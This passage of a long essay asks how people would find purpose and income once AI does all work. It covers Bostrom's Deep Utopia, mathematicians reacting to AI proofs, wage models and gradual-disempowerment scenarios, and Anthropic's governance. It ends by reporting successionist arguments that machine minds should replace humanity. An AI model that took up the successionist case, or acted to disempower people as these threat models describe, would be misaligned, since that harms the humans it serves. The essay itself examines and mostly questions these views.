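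Some critics doubt that such a world could exist. The writer Calum Chace points out that solving problems has always revealed new ones, though these would give people something to do only if machines left some for them to solve. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks creatures like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He also expects anyone living in such a future to have very different values from a present-day Western academic. That may well be true of the distant future, but if the forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years are right, the first people to face the problem will be alive today and have roughly today's values.

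### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom answers the worry in stages, each for people who want more from life than the previous stage offered. The table follows Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

| What someone might demand | Bostrom's answer | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To feel happy and purposeful | Safe, direct stimulation of the brain | The feelings may not be a response to anything |
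| To engage with something worthwhile | Great art and finished science, with enhanced powers of appreciation | Over a very long life, they might run out |
| To face a real chance of failure | Sport, games, climbing Everest without the helicopter | Perfect prediction could remove the suspense |
| To make a difference to somebody | One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest | The need is contrived |
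| To make a difference that nobody arranged | Religious ritual, or honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her | It depends on faith or on duties to the dead |

Alexander finds the Everest pledge gimmicky but mentions a more natural version. When a country cares about the World Cup, its players' efforts matter to millions of people, even though nobody needs the ball to go into the net.

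He is also less sure than Bostrom that sport would survive. If a computer could calculate from people's genes and training exactly how much each would lift next year, weightlifting would reward whoever missed the fewest sessions. He most likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines don't intervene, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse could die. Someone would have to decide whether the machines should rescue a climber who changes her mind after falling and calls for help.

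Bostrom also suggests that utopian lives could contain so much pleasure and beauty that a shortage of meaning would hardly matter. As Hammerton says, that claim requires a way to weigh one kind of good against another, and Bostrom doesn't offer one.

### The experience machine and the result machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection to happy feelings on demand. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined scientists who could stimulate a woman's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank. She would choose her experiences in advance and, once inside, forget about the tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, and they want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

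Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half preferred to stay.

Even if Nozick was right to reject the illusions of the experience machine, a climber in Bostrom's utopia is on a real mountain with real friends. Her situation is closer to that of someone who has the "result machine", a less famous device in Nozick's book that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. Nozick thought it would not satisfy people either, and that the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". If he was right, people want to do things themselves even when a machine would deliver the same result, and the climber still can, because she can leave the machine switched off.

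### Achievement without being needed

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection, so biology would have had it even if one of them had not. Few people would call Darwin's work pointless for that reason. He made a difference by bringing the theory about, even though he wasn't necessary for its discovery. But rediscovering natural selection today, when Darwin's book is already available, would be a much odder accomplishment.

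Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) helps explain what that biologist would still have. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads, through a person's competence, to a product. The product, such as standing on a summit, need not be worth anything, because much of the value comes from using one's will and reason. Difficulty depends on the effort a task takes from the person doing it, so the biologist's task stays just as hard when a machine can do it easily. Bradford does think a valuable product adds to the achievement. Redundant people could still achieve things, but they would lose a kind of achievement that many people care about most, such as finding a cure for a disease that nobody else could treat.

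According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and Bostrom concedes that a fully redundant life would fail this test. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough.

Some people already depend on others for everything. Few of us would tell a paralysed man that his life has no meaning because other people do everything for him. He might still badly miss being useful, and it would be wrong to dismiss that as a philosophical error. So the claim that purpose requires making a difference is false as a universal rule, although it may be true of what many people want.

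### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, climbing a mountain that has a helicopter service is a game. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there, because without them there would be no golf. Suits argued that in a utopia where machines supplied everything, including knowledge, people would have nothing left to do but play games. A man who built houses for love of carpentry, when anyone could have a house on demand, would be playing a game, and so would a scientist who worked out an answer he could have looked up.

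Suits considered this an ideal but saw a problem with it. At the end of the book, his hero has a vision in which the people of utopia realize that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives are worthless. Some of them persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, or that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher compares two futures and prefers the one built around games. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up with the machines and stay useful. Sutskever's reluctant suggestion that people become partly AI fits this future. In a "virtual utopia", people stop trying to run the world and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with deliberately low stakes, with or without computers. Danaher thinks a cyborg utopia would preserve much of the competition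 that makes work unpleasant, and that the technology for it is further away.

A game about ending malaria would be a poor substitute for ending malaria. But a solved world would have no malaria, and it would be wrong to want the disease back so that someone could have the satisfaction of curing it. Part of the loss of purpose would come from people getting what they had worked for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was less willing to leave everything serious to machines. In his *Fun Theory* posts of 2008 and 2009, he compared life to a video game, which doesn't improve by becoming ever easier. He argued that technology should remove bad work to make room for better challenges. He also complained that the lion Aslan turns the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books into hangers-on, and that the superintelligent Minds do the same to the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He took this as a reason not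 to create minds that would overshadow people in their own lives.

Yudkowsky treats how much machines do as a choice, whereas Bostrom mostly asks how to live once they can do everything. A well-designed superintelligence could leave people some of their difficulties, but somebody would have to choose which ones. The difficulties that make effort most worthwhile, such as disease and hunger, are the ones nobody could decently leave in place.

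### Would a long life become tedious?

People's purposes might also stop motivating them if medicine made their lives very long. Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. In the Karel Čapek play he uses as his example, an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

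Williams thought this would happen to anyone. People have what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of them. If she changes enough to acquire new ones, it is unclear why she should look forward to that person's life as her own.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures lose their appeal once people have had them. Climbing Everest once may be enough, but people go on enjoying food, music and friendship if they don't have too much at once. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom similarly suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. Williams could answer that people don't stay alive for pleasures like tea.

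His argument about character seems weaker. A ten-year-old has good reason to want to live to forty, even though she will care about mostly different things by then. Elina was also unusual in outliving everyone she loved, which would be much less of a problem if they could take the elixir too. In any case, boredom is a poor objection to the 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts, because Elina lived to 342.

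### What the builders say about meaning

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei briefly discussed this problem and wrote that "meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor" (quoted in candide-guevara, *thoughts on machines of loving grace*, 2025). He added that people could still spend years attempting something very difficult, as they do now when they take up research, try to become film actors or found companies. He didn't think it would matter much that an AI could do it better.

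He is right that machines threaten relationships less than work, because people want particular friends. But friends also rely on each other for loans, advice and childcare, and in Bostrom's world a machine would do most of that better. People would still have each other's company, which might be enough.

Amodei's difficult tasks are less convincing examples. A medical researcher wants patients to get better, and a founder wants customers. Suppose a researcher spends ten years finding a treatment that an AI could have supplied on the first day. Either patients waited ten years so that she could find it herself, or they already had the treatment and she was playing a game. The game could be absorbing and a real achievement, but it would not be what researchers do today.

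Altman expects people to find new jobs. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games. He hopes the jobs a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us, and has no doubt the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

The farmer would be wrong about many of our jobs. He might not recognize maintaining ambulance-dispatch software as work, but people could die if nobody did it. The comparison is reassuring only if something will depend on the future jobs too. If nothing does, the people doing them will either be mistaken about their importance or know that they are playing, as in Suits's utopia, except that they will be paid. Altman's better argument, in the same post, is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care much less about machines. If so, there should be some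 demand for human singers and football coaches however good the machines become.

David Chapman, who writes about meaning, thinks the worry rests on a mistake. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* ("eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn that averts disaster), Chapman (2026) argues that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them, and that people who look for meaning in a hoped-for future overlook what is in front of them. He also says that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many people enjoy the company at work more than the work itself. He suggests they could have the company without the tedium, in a greatly improved version of village life.

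Tedious work can still be useful, though, and most people think their own job is useful. In a 2019 study of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries, Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that 8 per cent thought their jobs were socially useless and another 17 per cent were unsure. Chapman may be right that new meanings would appear, but old villages held together partly because people needed their neighbours' help at harvest time, and machines could remove that kind of need.

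### Chess and Go

Chess has become more popular since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Computers now play much better than people, but few people watch them play each other. This supports Altman's claim about what people care about.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later studied 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950 and found that the professionals made better decisions and tried more new moves after AI surpassed people. But it does matter that a machine is better if someone's purpose is to be the best. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

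The programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) doubts that we can learn much about other work from chess. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, he points out that a chess result is no use to anyone outside chess, so a better engine replaced nobody. Scientists and engineers need mathematics, and they will use whichever mathematician is faster and cheaper. He also thinks very few people can keep up an activity for long just because they enjoy it, since they care about status and being useful. Chess gives its players status and an audience, so its survival shows only that people can do without being useful when they have both.

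### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adjust. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao told their international congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao advised his colleagues to ask why they did mathematics. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to.

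In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In October, an OpenAI model proved it, and their nine-year-old son told her she "got cooked". Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "alien craziness". Although she could no longer be the first to prove the conjecture, she was still curious about why it is true. She thought there might be a proof using more natural ideas, and imagined a future that would be heavenly for mathematicians with vision.

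Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, described a similar mixture of feelings. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he writes of "a loss of a principal guiding light" but mostly expresses awe. He had steered the work towards a promising analogy before Claude "far outpaced" him, and he hopes that everyone who loves mathematics will be able to enjoy "such transcendence".

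Alpöge clearly felt the kind of appreciation Bostrom has in mind. But he had also helped to find the proof, and he works for the company that made the AI, so he is a poor example of someone whom machines have made unnecessary. Others could not easily share the experience at first. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, though he expected mathematicians to simplify it enormously.

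People at the start of their careers sound much less hopeful. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who is excited about AI, describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt. The student wondered what the point of it all was. A secure income would relieve some of this distress, because some of it is about jobs. But Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, describes a "profound spiritual crisis" and finds no comfort in the idea of still writing proofs for fun.

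#### Theorems or understanding?

Many mathematicians answer Tao's question by quoting William Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis (2026) uses the line as a motto in *The fall of the theorem economy*. On this view, a machine's proof leaves much of the work undone. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze gives an example that Xena repeats. Two human mathematicians found a record-breaking elliptic curve and explained the geometry behind it. The curves that have since broken their record came only with equations, and Scholze commented that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

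Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls talk of shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He says that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of a theorem more than a beautiful explanation of an old one. Xena replies that prize-winning results usually brought new understanding too. Both can be right, because first proofs and new understanding used to come together, so mathematicians didn't have to choose between them.

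A proof that only a machine understands gives people no understanding, whereas a house keeps out the rain whoever built it. Mathematicians who realize only now that they always cared about understanding therefore differ from Suits's utopians, who are fond of hand-built houses, though the two may seem alike. Until someone invents the brain editing Bostrom describes, people have to work through a proof themselves to understand it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász sensibly wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

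For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires at least one author of each paper to show that they understand it. Authors may use AI, but all of them must be human, and one must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* are partly practical. The organizers feared a surge in submissions and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions did surge, with 1,665 on the public list, about twice the number in each of the two previous years.

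Under these rules, human understanding has a use, but only because mathematicians want to hear from one another. Borretti thinks even this use may not last, because he expects AI to become the better teacher and to advance mathematics so far that nobody could reach the frontier in a lifetime.

The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman sees nothing wrong with a value that people create for themselves. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he compares proofs to gold. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse the appraisers of changing their standards unfairly. Borretti predicts that AI will have better taste than mathematicians, but Braverman argues that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. It might predict their interests better than they could, but their interests would still be the ones that counted. This gives people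 authority but not much to do. Braverman adds that they can exercise that authority credibly only if many of them keep doing mathematics.

He also offers them a job that is not a game. People cannot govern machines that do most of the thinking if everyone defers to what the machines produce, so a society that wants to stay in charge needs many people who can follow at least some of the reasoning. Learning mathematics for that purpose would make a difference even if no human ever proved another important theorem, as long as people could still understand enough to check some of the machines' work and still wanted to be in charge.

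## Who would share the gains if human work were no longer needed?

Most adults need an income from work. When machines took over weaving and telephone switchboards, employers eventually found other work for people. Korinek and Suh (2024) explain in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* why that might not happen again. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as reading an answer or deciding whether to try again. A new job, like writing prompts for an AI system, combines old tasks in a new way. If machines can do all the old tasks, they can do the new job as soon as someone invents it.

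### When wages rise, stall or fall

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. While people still have to do some of the work, extra machines make the human part more valuable, so investment pushes wages up. But if automation moves faster, there are too few tasks left that only people can do. Some workers then do tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than a machine would cost. Workers in the model can all do the same jobs, so everyone's wage falls to that level.

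| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |

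In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. The starting values in the simulations imply that wages settle nearly two-thirds below their initial level.

These results are illustrations, and two changes to the model alter them a great deal. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI speeds up invention, everything becomes more productive and wages can recover after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but don't combine them in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

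A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything. But it would be hard to insist on human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer. A government could instead slow down automation. This keeps wages growing in the 20-year scenario, but the country eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. That seems a very expensive way to support workers, because the government could have paid them far more by letting automation proceed and taxing the extra output.

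### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect human work to survive often cite David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 4 haircuts in an hour, while a barber can write 1 report or give 2 haircuts. The machine gives up 25 reports for each haircut and the barber gives up only half a report, so the barber should cut hair and leave the reports to the machine.

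The principle doesn't determine how much haircuts will pay. If anyone can rent as many machines as they like for £1 an hour, a machine haircut costs 25p. Unless customers prefer a human, the barber can't charge more than that, so she earns 50p an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion for the whole economy. Once computing power is plentiful enough, machines do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, and nobody earns more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. People may keep other work for themselves, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because it pays too little to be worth automating.

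Still, the barber isn't necessarily poorer. Reports now cost 1p each, so an hour's pay buys 50, while she could once have written only one in that time. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that AGI can't reduce workers' total pay if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If it did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there.

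This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Workers in such a zone would have to outbid machine owners for land and energy. Restrepo's proof also compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. Today's workers earn much more than they could without equipment, partly because so much of it is useless without someone to run it. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose that advantage when machines can run themselves, and wages fall to what people would earn without machines. The guarantee also covers only workers' total pay, so many individuals could lose.

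In both models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero if machines can do everything. If output rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 to 5 per cent, total labour income would fall by a sixth.

| | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

Workers' total pay falls by a sixth, and the owners' income rises nearly 24-fold. A tax of just over 1 per cent on the owners' income would make up the workers' loss, but the workers might not have the power to get the money.

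### Would governments and companies still need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies treat people well partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on workers has good reason to keep those workers educated and healthy. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. The paper suggests that this dependence may protect people even more than voting and consumer choice do, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

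AI could supply the revenue, officials and soldiers that governments now get from people. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to a competitor that didn't, and the competitor could spend some of its profits lobbying against rules that protected human jobs. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Solving alignment would not prevent either outcome, because a perfectly obedient system can serve an organization that no longer needs most people.

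Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments that depend on oil money often neglect their citizens, because educating them doesn't produce more oil. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on income from AI to behave the same way. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

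An economy could keep growing with very few human consumers, which weakens the common objection that companies can't let everyone become poor because they need customers. Rich owners can be customers too. Drago and Laine imagine them spending their money on colonizing Mars or making themselves more secure, while companies sell each other energy and computer chips.

### The evidence from oil states

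Oil states differ too much for oil alone to explain how their people fare. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s ruled both. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

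Eibl and Hertog think that how well rulers treat their people depends on whether they fear a revolt. The sultan of Oman, for example, had reason to buy his people's support. This suggests that a government can treat people well without needing their work, as long as it fears them. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that fear too.

Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, and ordinary people benefit from it. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

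Norway is also a less complete test than it seems. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, against 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so Norway still depends heavily on people who work and pay taxes. No country has yet shown what a democracy does when it can manage without them. (The Democratic Republic of Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, is poor despite an estimated $24 trillion of minerals, but those minerals are still in the ground. They can't show what a government does with easy money.)

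Pensions give some reason to expect that people without work would still get a share. Rich democracies pay large sums to people who have stopped working, and politicians rarely dare to cut them, because pensioners vote. Voters who had lost their jobs would also be numerous and have time for politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. People who saw themselves losing power might vote to interrupt it.

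Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting can continue while becoming less meaningful, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Any government that held back would also lose ground to competing countries. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that democracies would fail to respond. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho seems to strike the right balance in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

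### Who would pay, and could they stop?

If people can't rely on being needed, it matters a great deal whether anyone could take their income away.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would control it | Could they withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers, increasingly the owners of capital | Government | Yes, by changing the law |
| Musk's "universal high income" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
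| Shares held in a public fund | Taxpayers, or companies that give up shares | Government | Yes, by cutting the dividend |
| Shares in each person's own name | Taxpayers, or companies that give up shares | The person | Only by taxing or seizing property |
| Wide access to superintelligence | AI companies and their customers | AI companies | Yes, by changing the price or terms |
| Amodei's wage insurance and incentives to keep staff | Taxpayers | Government | Yes, by changing the law |

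A basic income is the simplest of these, and the trials so far have tested only small, temporary payments to people who could still get jobs. At a technology conference in Paris in 2024, Musk said that in a benign future probably nobody would have a job and everyone would have a "universal high income", but he did not say who would pay for it. Machines that produce enough for everyone would make such an income possible, but their owners would still have to hand over some of what the machines produce.

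#### Shares in the machines

Owning some of the machines would give people an income without a job. Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why ownership matters more than it used to. In the past, when rich people bought more hammers, each hammer became less useful and the workers who could use one became more valuable, which limited how far inequality could grow. Robots can work without people, so their owners could keep getting richer without raising anyone's wages.

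Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for company shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half have about half their wealth in housing, which is unlikely to gain much from automation. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, accounted for 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and account for 19 per cent now.

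Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep global tax on capital, or on the income from it, is essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. It would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their machines to places with lower taxes. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that he kept losing track of the separate parts of this argument, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One such assumption here is that the legal owners of very capable machines will go on controlling them.

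Alaska shows why it matters who holds the shares. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. A government would find it harder to take back shares that people held in their own names. But some people would sell theirs or lose them in bad investments, and their children would have none unless each generation received new shares.

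#### Access to AI

Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available. In 2024 he also suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away.

Access to an AI system would make people's lives easier but would give them little to sell. If everyone can ask the same system to do their accounts, nobody can earn a living by doing accounts with it. A share of computing power that they could sell, by contrast, would be capital, and would give them an income for as long as other people wanted to buy it. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns.

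A company's promise is also easier to withdraw than a law. OpenAI originally limited its investors' profits so that any profits above the limit would go to the public if AGI came to dominate the economy. Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that the company was already trying to remove the limit.

#### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed help in two stages. First, wage insurance would compensate people who had to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives would encourage employers not to lay off staff. A driver whose pay fell from £40,000 to £30,000 a year might receive the missing £10,000. Amodei wants to slow job losses and give society time to adapt. If demand for labour fell permanently, the government would move to long-term income support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He also mentions giving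 everyone a capital account.

The first stage would be useful while there were still other jobs to move to, but it would do nothing for a driver who couldn't find one. The taxes in the second stage would cost Anthropic and its shareholders money, which makes Amodei's proposal more credible, but he doesn't say how high they should be.

#### People in other countries

These proposals mostly help citizens of countries that can tax AI companies or their owners. Poor countries have usually caught up by importing equipment and putting their many workers to better use. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines can replace workers, which would leave countries roughly as unequal as their stocks of capital. Drago and Laine think governments would struggle to extend a basic income to people who aren't citizens. A global tax could raise money for poor countries too, but rich countries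 would have to agree to share it, and they would no longer need workers in poor countries.

### Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Each ordinary share will carry one vote, but *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders will jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, so public shareholders can't outvote them.

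However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to elect the other three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's central bank. They are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and they choose their own successors.

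This arrangement gives the trust power to put the public's interests ahead of profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit company, which protects its directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety first. That status allows the directors to share the gains, but nothing in the voting structure requires them to. Amodei himself writes that AI companies need more checks on their power than other private businesses, and that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

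A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to Claude can't vote for Anthropic's trustees or directors, or for the American government that could tax the company. Anthropic's employees have slightly more say. If the trust wants to fill one particular seat among its four directors, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let the employees decide. That check would be much weaker if Claude did most of the company's work and few employees were left to vote.

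## Whose ends should count, and what does the public want?

Anthropic's trustees are at least supposed to consider the public's interests. Some technologists instead favour succession, in which machine minds replace humanity as the main bearers of civilisation, even if humanity dies out. If they are right, a singularity could be a great success without serving human ends.

### The case for succession

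The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the case in *Mind Children* (1988). He pointed out that people now store much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, that culture could carry on without people, and humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". This didn't trouble him. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of adults.

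But children outlive parents who were going to die anyway, and they usually continue the family, whereas machines could end every family at once. Moravec also expected a much gentler period first. His *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a world around 2050 in which people live on taxes from robot industries, a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole species. Humans keep the vote, and engineers design the robots to enjoy serving people.

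Richard Sutton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks power will inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented by it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in September 2025: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

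The last step is less certain than Sutton suggests, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. To argue that we should welcome it, Sutton asks us to take "the point of view of the universe", from which designed minds are a great new stage after stars, planets and life. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to justify being open to change. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, his reply began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

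Effective accelerationists (e/acc) also appeal to the universe. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He wants to follow the "will of the universe", by which he means a physical tendency towards civilizations that capture and use more energy. But the existence of a physical tendency doesn't give us a reason to help it along.

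A more careful argument is that AI might discover moral truths people have missed. An essay from Forethought, a research organization, argues that a future based on roughly today's values would probably lack almost all the value it could have had. The essay is mainly about whether to hand the future to AI rather than when to do it.

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, holds symposiums on building a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one in New York in September 2025, which staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if humans died out, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. Other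 attendees wanted people to merge with machines. Vox says successionism is no longer a fringe view, but attending a symposium is weak evidence of agreeing with it, and nobody seems to have counted the successionists at any laboratory.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, suggests that people who build AI while worrying about it want a story in which they are heroes, and that succession gives them one. That may explain the idea's appeal, but it can't show that the idea is wrong.

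### What did Larry Page say?

The best-known successionist remark, attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page, comes second-hand from Elon Musk. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said the company existed "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk said that Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and had accused him of favouring humans over future digital life. Musk had an obvious interest in presenting himself to the jury as humanity's defender.

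However, the physicist Max Tegmark had told much the same story in *Life 3.0* in 2017, years before the lawsuit. Tegmark heard the two men argue at a party and wrote that Page used the word. In Tegmark's summary, Page believed that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* attributes this view to Page without mentioning that the wording is Tegmark's. Tegmark isn't entirely independent either, since Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

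Page probably did say something of the kind. But neither account shows that he would accept machines killing people, since digital minds could be free while humans lived on. Musk has twice posted that humanity may be a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then stops. In 2014 he hoped this wasn't true, but in April 2025, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* notes, he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be.

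### Would better minds be a reason to replace us?

Successionists give different reasons, but many of them rely on something like this argument:

1. Value lies in minds, whatever species they belong to.
2. Machine minds could have much more of whatever makes minds valuable, such as happiness or understanding.
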